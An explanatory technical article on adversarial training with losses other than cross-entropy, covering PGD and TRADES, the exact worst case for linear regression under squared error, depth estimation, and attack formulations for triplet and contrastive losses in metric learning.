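# Adversarial training with ranking, metric, regression and other losses beyond cross-entropy

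## What is adversarial training, and what does it take from cross-entropy?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little harm to its outputs. At each training step, an attack procedure alters the inputs, within a fixed limit, to make the model's error as large as possible, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and trained them with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a loss function (a score of how bad an output is) that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct class.

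Many other models predict a number, place images in a space where distance represents dissimilarity, rank a list, or produce many outputs at once. Developers also tune language models on people's preferences between two answers. Each of these tasks has its own loss, and standard adversarial training relies on several features of cross-entropy that these losses lack.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

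An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to a person but that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a large network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. When the researchers changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes to mislead this particular network, its accuracy fell to 3.5%.

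The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on the change. Papers often rescale pixel values from the 0 to 255 range to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both are proxies for the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the training problem as a minimum over a maximum, a form that statisticians have used since Abraham Wald's work around 1940:

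$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. The pair comes from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, in practice the average over training examples. L is the loss, δ is the perturbation, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. For an ℓ∞ budget, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every δ with no entry larger than ε in size. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most on one input. In the outer minimisation, the learner chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss on an input stays low enough for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input.

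### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending on its negative. One round of training on an image x goes as follows.

1. Pick a random point within the budget around x and start there.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
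3. Where a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Repeat the signed step and the projection a set number of times.
4. Hold the perturbed image fixed, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

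where Π is the projection and t counts the steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, and tested with twenty steps. Using only the sign has a practical purpose. Gradients at the clean image are typically too small for quick progress, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain, and the sign throws that smallness away. It cannot rescue a gradient of exactly zero, which has no sign and leaves the pixel where it was.

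Repeating the gradient step matters too. When Mądry and colleagues trained the network against a single-step attack, it reached 95.1% accuracy on images from that attack and 0.0% on images from PGD. To test whether PGD itself comes close to the true maximum loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient attacks will not easily find a much higher loss, but it comes from cross-entropy on two small image collections and may not carry over to a loss with a different shape.

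The weight update in the fourth step needs some justification. A change in the weights alters the worst-case loss directly, by altering the loss at the current worst-case input, and it may also move the worst-case input somewhere else. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, the second effect drops out of the gradient. If δ* is the single worst perturbation at the current weights, and the loss is smooth enough in those weights, then

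$$\nabla_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta,x+\delta^{*},y)$$

Under the theorem, the trainer can find the worst-case input, hold it fixed, and compute the weight gradient there as if it were ordinary data, without differentiating through the attack. PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the procedure works well in practice for classifiers.

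The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy by about forty.

### TRADES, and where classifiers stand now

The best-known variant makes this exchange adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways: it was wrong on the clean input already, or it was right but the input lies within ε of the boundary between classes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

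$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big(L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities on the clean input, and x′ ranges over the inputs within the budget. The first term is the clean loss. The second is a penalty, weighted by 1/λ, on how far an attacker can move the model's prediction from its clean prediction. The penalty does not use the label y, so it can use unlabelled data, and the same kind of penalty suits any model whose outputs can be compared.

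The attack inside TRADES would never move if it started exactly at the clean input x, because the two predictions are identical there, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to x before the first step. The same problem arises with other losses.

They also give a small example of why robustness can reduce accuracy. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into pieces of length ε, and the correct label alternates from each piece to the next. A classifier that follows the labels makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker who can move points by up to ε can push any of them across a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error with or without an attack. The trade-off is less severe on real images, but it still appears. On CIFAR-10, with a medium-sized network,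 raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with 1/λ at 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

Those figures are out of date. In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's (2026) survey, *VanillaBench*, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the earlier PGD attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks, including two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. Comparing the new result with the earlier PGD results therefore understates the progress, if anything. The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below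 100%. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people classify attacked images with about 90% accuracy, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label.

### What cross-entropy supplies

A classifier produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Four features of this setup make the recipe above work smoothly.

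Each input has a label that stays the same as the model's weights change, so the attacker knows from the start which answer to push the model away from.

The loss is a sum over separate examples. Provided the network handles each image on its own, a perturbation to one image affects one term only, and the attack on a whole batch splits into independent small attacks:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\sum_{i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)=\sum_{i}\max_{\delta_i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

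The gradient gives the attacker something to follow even on an image that the model classifies correctly with great confidence. The formula that Croce and Hein give for it can be rearranged into one term for each wrong class j:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

With finite scores no probability is exactly 0, so the factors $p_j$ never vanish. The terms could still in principle cancel at some input, and on a computer a $p_y$ close enough to 1 rounds to 1, which makes the computed gradient zero. Croce and Hein show that in one published CIFAR-10 defence this happened at almost every pixel, so PGD failed and the model looked robust. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work. Researchers call such false robustness gradient masking.

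Finally, a high loss usually, but not always, goes with a wrong answer. If the loss is below ln 2 (≈ 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (≈ 2.30) leaves the correct class with less than a tenth, so some other class must have more and the answer must be wrong. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) bases its objection to the standard objective on this mismatch between loss and error. In its example, with ten classes and round numbers, one perturbation leaves 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on a second class and 0.10 on each of the others, so the answer is right and the loss is 2.21. Another leaves 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a wrong one, so the answer is wrong and the loss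 is 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

Their remedy is to have the attacker maximise the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the correct one, while the learner still minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, this produced robustness comparable to standard adversarial training and removed robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on test images to decline late in training. The comparable robustness suggests that the loose link does little harm with ten classes. However, the ambiguous range widens with the number of classes, and its upper end reaches 6.9 for a thousand classes.

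### Embeddings, triplets and Recall@1

Some models have no list of classes to choose from. A face-recognition system must handle people who were absent from its training data, so it learns an embedding instead: a vector for each input, placed so that similar inputs lie close together. *FaceNet* (2015) trained such a system on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor image, a positive (another image of the same person) and a negative (an image of someone else). Write d(a,p) for the distance between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive, and d(a,n) for the distance between those of the anchor and the negative. The triplet loss is

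$$L=\max\big(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

where m is the margin, the amount by which the negative should be farther away than the positive. *FaceNet* uses squared distances; Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, use plain ones. The difference d(a,p) − d(a,n) is the triplet's hardness, and a hardness above zero means that the triplet is misordered, with the stranger closer than the match.

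Users of such a model care about retrieval, meaning whether the stored image nearest to a query image shows the right thing. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which it does. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) defines the general form, Recall@k, which counts a query as a success if at least one of its k nearest items has the same class. These models are no safer than classifiers. When Panum and colleagues used PGD to attack ordinarily trained ones on three image collections, Recall@1 fell from 59.1% or more to 4.0% or less.

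### Which features the other losses lack

| Loss or measure | Fixed target for each input | Separate term for each input | Gradient never exactly zero | High loss means a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes, before rounding | Usually |
| Squared error | Yes | Yes | No | No line between right and wrong |
| Triplet loss | No | No | No | For the triplet, above the margin; for retrieval, not always |
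| Rank measures | No | No | No | They count errors directly |
| Multi-output losses | Yes | Yes, but the outputs share one perturbation | Depends on the parts | Not for each output |

Squared error, the square of the difference between a predicted number and the true one, keeps the label and the separate terms. Its gradient is proportional to that difference, so it is zero when the prediction is exact and close to zero on the training data of a well-fitted model. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) bases its attack on the assumption that the prediction roughly equals the truth. Regression also has no class boundary to cross. A classifier's scores can shift a good deal without changing the class, whereas any shift in a predicted number counts as some error. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margins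 and no formal definition of an attack. It follows *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) in treating a successful attack as a symptom of numerical instability, in which a small change in the input causes a large change in the output.

Triplet loss departs further from the pattern because it provides no fixed target vector for each image. The natural target is the centre of the image's class in the embedding space, but its position isn't known until training ends. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) argues that the standard objective cannot apply because the data have no explicit label. That is a little too strong, since class labels determine which images may form a triplet. The loss also depends on three images at once, so the attack no longer splits into a separate problem for each image, and the attack's designer must choose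 which of the three to change.

The gradient is also a problem. With a margin of 0.2 and distances of 0.5 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative, the loss is zero and stays zero for small movements of any of the three embeddings, so PGD has no direction to follow. *FaceNet* reports that many possible triplets already satisfy the margin, so it selects hard ones for training. Training on hard triplets can cause collapse when an attacker makes them harder still. The loss exceeds the margin m exactly when the triplet is misordered, which is a simpler link between loss and error than cross-entropy has. But a misordered triplet need not cause a retrieval error, because another image of the right person may be closer to the query than either the positive or the negative.

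Recall@1 and other rank measures count the errors that matter, but counting makes them poor training losses. Recall@1 changes only when a different item becomes the nearest, so it jumps at those points and is flat everywhere else. Classification accuracy has the same problem, which is why cross-entropy is used as a smooth surrogate. Rank is harder to approximate smoothly because an item's position depends on the distances to all the other items in the collection.

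With several outputs the difficulty lies inside a single input. A vision model may label every pixel of a street scene, or estimate depth and name objects together, and its loss adds up a term $L_k$ for each output k. All the terms see the same perturbation, so the attacker cannot choose the worst one for each:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\sum_k L_k(x+\delta)\ \le\ \sum_k\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L_k(x+\delta)$$

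The two sides are equal only if one perturbation is the worst for every output. Otherwise, the gradients of the terms with respect to the pixels point in different directions and can partly cancel. The total may also rise steeply because one depth estimate is badly wrong while the other outputs remain correct.

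## What happens when the loss is squared error?

When a linear model is trained with squared error, the attacker's problem has a short exact solution, which explains much of what happens in larger regression models.

### The exact worst case for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving the prediction w·x. Its error on one example is the residual, r = y − w·x, and its loss is r². An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the residual to r − w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves the prediction furthest by changing every entry of the input by the full ε, up or down. The largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the attacker picks the signs so that the shift adds to the existing error, the result is

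$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, the prediction is 2 − 1 = 1, so the residual is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The prediction is too low, so the attacker lowers it further by reducing the first input to 0.9 and raising the second to 1.1. The new prediction is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The residual grows by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to 0.8, and the loss rises to 0.64.

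For an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁. In the example this length is about 2.24, so the residual grows to only 0.72. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for every convex loss that grows with the size of the residual. This holds because the attacker can move the prediction anywhere within an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of its ends.

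### Zero gradient at a perfect fit

The gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is −2(y − w·x)w. If y in the example were 1, the prediction would be exact and the gradient would be zero, so PGD starting from the clean input would never move. But the perturbations (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) change the prediction to 1.3 and 0.7, and both raise the loss from 0 to 0.09. As with TRADES, a random start solves the problem. PGD can then move in either direction, since both raise the loss equally.

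The attack is less reliable when the prediction is already close to the target. If y is 1.1, the worst perturbation lowers the prediction to 0.7 and gives a loss of 0.16, while the opposite one raises it to 1.3 and gives a loss of 0.04. One random start in four puts the prediction above 1.1, and small gradient steps from there lead to the lower peak. A single random start can therefore understate the worst-case loss by a factor of four. Running the attack from several starting points and keeping the highest loss makes this error unlikely.

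Nobody needs PGD for a linear model, but a deep network has the same difficulty at each training example that it fits well.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on large weights

Averaging the worst-case loss over n training examples with residuals $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and multiplying out the square, gives three terms:

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\epsilon\|w\|_1\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

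The first is the ordinary squared-error loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties to prevent overfitting. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂², which shrinks all of them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget behaves much like the lasso, and with an ℓ2 budget much like ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted all four to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As they varied the budget or the penalty, the weights from the lasso and from ℓ∞ training followed almost indistinguishable paths. They also proved that the solutions coincide, for a suitable penalty weight λ, when the targets are positive, the inputs have mean zero and the fitted weights are small enough.

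The middle term multiplies ‖w‖₁ by the average absolute residual, so the penalty grows automatically when the data are noisy. The lasso's standard error guarantee requires a λ proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same order for ℓ∞ adversarial training with a perturbation budget that does not depend on the noise level.

The other difference comes from the sharp corner in |r| at zero, which holds residuals at exactly zero in the same way that the corner in the lasso penalty holds weights at exactly zero. When there are more weights than examples and ε is below a threshold that depends on the data, adversarial training fits every training example perfectly. Of all the perfect fits, it selects the one with the smallest ‖w‖₁ (or ‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget), and changing ε below the threshold does not change this solution.

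The switch can be seen with a single training example in which x has length 1 and y is 1, under an ℓ2 budget ε. The best weights fit this example exactly for any ε below 1 and are all zero for any ε above 1. Ridge regression and the lasso approach a perfect fit only gradually, as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, adversarial training switched abruptly at the predicted threshold. The simulations also showed that the best budget for training is not always the one the attacker will use.

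### The price in clean error

Smaller weights limit what an attacker can do, but they also move the model away from the best clean predictor. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate the exchange exactly. They assume that the inputs are independent standard normal variables, that the target is w₀·x plus normal noise with variance σ², and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. The expected clean error of a model with weights w is then

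$$R=\sigma^2+\|w-w_0\|_2^2$$

The residual is normal with variance R, so its average absolute value is √(2R/π). Putting this into the expanded worst-case loss gives the expected attacked error:

$$A=R+2\epsilon\|w\|_2\sqrt{2R/\pi}+\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The true weights w₀ minimise the clean error R but not the attacked error A. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the weights that optimally trade off the two are always a scaled-down version of w₀. When w₀ has length 1, the noise variance is 1 and ε = 0.5, the true weights have a clean error of 1 and an attacked error of 2.05. Halving them raises the clean error to 1.25 and lowers the attacked error to 1.76.

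These formulas describe errors over the whole population, so collecting more data does not remove the conflict. As the number of training examples per weight grows, adversarial training gets arbitrarily close to the optimal compromises, and the training budget determines which one it approaches.

With little data, adversarial training can reduce clean error as well as adversarial error. An unpenalised model overfits when there are fewer examples than weights, and moderate adversarial training acts as a penalty that counteracts the overfitting. The benefit shrinks as the amount of data grows. With ten examples per weight, clean error barely changes at very small perturbation budgets, then rises quickly as the budget increases. When adversarial training improves clean error, the reason may therefore be only that the ordinary model lacked a suitable penalty.

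### Which answer counts as correct?

All the errors so far compare the prediction with the observed target y, which includes noise. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, instead compare it with the underlying function f(x), the average target at input x. The difference matters because an attacker who knows y also knows the direction of the noise and can push the prediction the opposite way.

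The example with true weights of length 1 shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the outcome. Of the attacked error of 2.05, 1 comes from the noise alone and 0.80 from the cross-term, in which the attacker exploits the noise. The remaining 0.25 is the attacked error measured against f, and an attacker who has to act before the outcome is known can do only this much damage. Trainers and testers still usually use y because they cannot observe f.

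Both measures keep the correct answer at its value for the original input. For image classification this is reasonable, since a faint change to the pixels does not turn a cat into a dog. In regression the true answer often changes with the input, and the remaining 0.25 comes entirely from this change. Writing $\hat f$ for the fitted model and x′ for the attacked input, the error splits into two parts:

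$$\hat f(x')-f(x)=\big[\hat f(x')-f(x')\big]+\big[f(x')-f(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the model's error at the new input. The second is the change in the true function's value, which would remain even if the model were perfect.

Whether that movement should count as error depends on what the perturbation represents. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use from the outdoor temperature. If someone falsifies the temperature reading, the energy use doesn't change, so f(x) is still the right answer. But if the temperature really changes, the right answer is f(x′), and a model trained to ignore the change will be wrong. With f(x′) as the target, the true weights in the linear example would have no error beyond the noise, with or without an attack, and the trade-off between clean and attacked error would disappear. In a table of measurements, the right target has to be decided separately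 for each column.

### How far more data can help

Peng and Yang also work out the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its attacked error on the hardest function in a given class. They make no assumption that the function is linear, only that it has a certain smoothness β. Functions with β = 1 have a limited slope, lower values allow rougher functions, and higher values also require smooth derivatives. For squared error against f, with n training examples, d inputs and perturbations of length at most ε, the rate is, up to constant factors,

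$$\epsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

The second term is the usual rate without an attacker and falls as n grows, while the first does not depend on n. For functions of one input with limited slope, a thousand examples bring the second term down to 0.01, and the first term begins to dominate once ε exceeds about 0.1. With a million examples, this happens once ε exceeds about 0.01. The constants make these figures rough, but a small enough attack does not change the rate, and against a larger one extra data soon stop helping. Making the function smoother than β = 1 does not reduce the first term either, because even a very smooth function can have a slope.

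Low average error on clean inputs does not guarantee any of this. A model can be wrong at many isolated points and still have almost no average error, because random inputs rarely land on them, but an attacker can move an ordinary input to the nearest one. Peng and Yang therefore use an estimator that fits a separate polynomial in each small region, using data from a neighbourhood at least as wide as the attacker's budget. This estimator reaches the optimal rate, but whether adversarial training also does so is an open question.

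They do connect the attacked error to TRADES, whose objective with squared error is

$$T=\mathbb{E}\Big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2+\max_{x'}\,(\hat f(x')-\hat f(x))^2\Big]$$

The attacked error against f is at least one fifth and at most twice the difference between T and the noise variance. A model with a low T therefore also has a low attacked error against f, although training never uses f.

### Perturbing features instead of inputs

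The exact formula fails for curved functions. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, recover it by changing what the attacker perturbs. A kernel method converts each input into a long, possibly infinite, list of features and fits a linear model to them. The resulting function can be curved in the original inputs. If the attacker perturbs the features directly, with a limit δ on the length of the change, the worst-case loss is

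$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2$$

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector on the features. Protection against this attack carries over to the original inputs, since any change to an input that moves its features by at most δ is already included. The approach is also somewhat pessimistic, because many changes to the features correspond to no possible input. To train the model, the researchers repeatedly solve a ridge regression and update the weight of each example. The cost of each solution grows with the cube of the number of examples, unless one uses approximations.

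They tested the method on Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting a shellfish's age from its measurements. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the targets that the model explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always predicting the average.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, no attack | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
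| ℓ∞ attack on the inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Attack on the features, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Attack on the features, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The smaller feature budget improved robustness and barely lowered the clean score. The larger one gave the best result under the strongest attack but lost a third of the clean score. Training on attacked inputs hardly changed the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that its training problem is harder to optimise. Because a baseline so close to no defence is easy to beat, the comparison is better evidence of the input problem's difficulty than of the best that input training could achieve.

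### Deep networks on tables of measurements

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained neural networks on two small tables of data to predict wine quality scores and the energy efficiency of buildings. The networks were Bayesian, so each weight had a probability distribution instead of a single value. The standard adversarial training in their comparison used one-step attacks on half of each batch. Two alternatives varied the attack. One used a random mixture of several attack methods, and the other used a second network that learns to generate perturbations.

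The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), so lower is better. The attack was 50-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2.

| Training | Wine, clean | Wine, attacked | Energy, clean | Energy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 |
| One-step attacks | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 |
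| Learned attacks | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 |

Wine scores run from 0 to 10, so an error of 15 means that the ordinary network's predictions fell outside the scale. Standard adversarial training more than halved the error but left it far too large to be useful. Weak training attacks can't fully explain this, because the network's error was 6.75 even under a one-step attack like those in its training. They may be part of the explanation, since one full-length step along the gradient finds the exact worst case in a linear model whenever the fit is imperfect, but may miss it in a nonlinear network. Arce and colleagues credit the varied attacks with the improvement.

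None of the three defences clearly increased error on clean data. On the energy data, clean error varied far more between runs than between methods. The results depend on treating the original target as still correct after the perturbation, but a wine whose chemistry really changed by that amount might deserve a different score.

### Depth from images

Depth estimation is regression on a much larger scale, because the model predicts a distance for every pixel. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) used Monodepth2, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, and KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car. They pasted images of objects such as cars into the scenes and perturbed only the pasted object.

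Monodepth2 learns without measured depths, so the researchers used the original network's predictions on clean images as targets for the squared error. Fine-tuning starts from that same network, so the squared error on clean images is initially zero and its input gradient vanishes, as in the linear example with y = 1. Their attack avoids this problem because it does not maximise the training loss. Instead, it increases the estimated depth, so that the object seems farther away. As a result, training covers only errors that overestimate depth.

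On clean images, Monodepth2's average absolute error was 2.13 metres before adversarial training with PGD and squared error, and 2.15 after. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the training reduced its error on the object from 11.68 metres to 1.64. For a second network, DepthHints, the training reduced the error under the same attack from 6.44 metres to 1.76 and left the clean error at 2.02. The clean figures are averages over whole scenes and the attacked figures cover only the object, so the two are not directly comparable. At twice the attack budget, the trained Monodepth2's error rose to 5.04 metres.

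A reconstruction loss worked better than squared error. Cheng and colleagues used it to train the network to reconstruct one camera view from a neighbouring one, using its estimated depths to place each pixel. With the same PGD attack in training, this loss reduced the attacked error to 1.38 metres at the original budget and 3.81 at double that budget, with a clean error of 2.17. The choice of training attack mattered more when the threat changed. Against an attacker who could alter a tenth of the object's pixels by any amount, the network trained with PGD and squared error was wrong by 1.18 metres, while one trained on that kind of attack with the reconstruction loss was wrong by 0.25.

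Results for stereo depth estimation, which compares the views from two cameras, are much less encouraging. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tried to protect three networks against printed patterns that disrupt this comparison. Training directly on its pattern attack would have been too slow, so it used 20-step PGD instead. After training, PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo produced unusable depth maps, even with a learning rate ten times smaller. Mocha still worked well on clean images but remained vulnerable to the patterns. The PGD attack targeted the stage that matches features between the two views rather than the error in the final depth, so these failures do not show that adversarial training on the depth error would fail.

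## Which inputs does the attacker change when the loss compares several?

A regression loss compares one prediction with one target, so the attacker has only one input to change. A loss over pairs or triplets compares images with each other. The same image can be the anchor in one triplet, the positive in another and the negative in a third, and a perturbation that raises the loss in one triplet may lower it in another. The designer therefore has to decide which images the attacker may change and whether an image keeps the same perturbation in every comparison.

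### Three ways to set up the attack

Panum and colleagues use the triplet loss and the simpler contrastive loss, which takes two images. The contrastive loss is the distance between the two images' embeddings if they belong to the same class, and a margin minus that distance if they don't. An image's total loss is an average over its comparisons with the rest of the training data. There are three ways to add an attacker.

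In the first, the attacker perturbs all n training images together. For a loss ℓ over pairs, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\ell_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,x_j+\delta_j)$$

with every δ inside the budget. This is the most literal translation of the min-max problem, but it is impractical. Ordinary training updates the weights after each small batch, whereas here the worst perturbation of one image depends on the perturbations of all the others. Stanford Online Products (SOP), a collection of eBay photographs, has about 60,000 training images. At the usual image size, a single attack would have to choose about nine billion pixel values jointly, and the next weight update would make them out of date. The joint attack also leaves no room for sampling, the selection of informative pairs and triplets on which these models depend.

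The second formulation moves the maximum inside the sum. The attacker takes one triplet at a time and changes one member of it, here the positive:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(a,p,n)\in T}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_\theta(a,\,p+\delta,\,n)$$

where T is the set of sampled triplets. Each term is now a small separate attack that PGD can handle. This attacker is stronger than the joint one in one respect and weaker in another. It can give the same image a different perturbation in each triplet, but it has to leave the other two images clean.

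The third formulation keeps the comparisons clean and adds a penalty on how far an attacker can move each embedding:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat L_\theta(x_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}d(x_i+\delta,\,x_i)\Big]$$

Here $\hat L$ is the image's average clean loss and λ weights the penalty. As in TRADES, the penalty uses no label and the attack needs a random start. Fine-tuning methods for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, use a similar penalty but measure the movement from the original model's embedding.

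This penalty can help keep the correct match ranked first in retrieval. Suppose a query is closer to its correct match than to any wrong image by a gap g. If an attack moves the query's embedding by a distance s, the correct match gets at most s farther away and a wrong image at most s closer, so the correct match still ranks first as long as 2s is less than g. Panum and colleagues prove a version of this for embeddings that move at most L times as far as the input, showing that no attack of size ε succeeds if L is at most g/(2ε). The penalty makes this condition easier to meet by reducing the movement on training images, but it doesn't guarantee that the condition holds for new ones.

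### A worked triplet

A triplet with d(a,p) = 0.6, d(a,n) = 0.9 and a margin of 0.2 has a hardness of −0.3 and zero loss, so the hinge (the cut-off at zero) gives the attacker no gradient. The hardness still has a gradient, so an attacker can get past this flat region by maximising the hardness instead. If the attack moves the distances to 0.8 and 0.75, the hardness becomes 0.05 and the loss 0.25. The triplet is now misordered, and the learner gets a useful gradient from an example that gave none when clean.

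The damage depends on which images the attacker may change. Suppose that a perturbation can move any one embedding by up to 0.2. The worst outcomes occur when the three embeddings lie on a line with the anchor between the other two:

| Images changed | d(a,p) | d(a,n) | Hardness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
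| Anchor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Perturbing the anchor does more damage than perturbing the positive or the negative, because the anchor appears in both distances. Panum and colleagues nevertheless perturb the positive during training, which leaves the distances to the negatives unchanged. Training can become unstable when those distances get too small. Stronger attacks raise the risk of collapse, and methods such as hardness manipulation reduce that risk by controlling how hard the attacker makes each triplet.

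In retrieval, the attacker usually controls the query, which corresponds to the anchor in the loss. Training on perturbed positives can still help, because the same network embeds every image.

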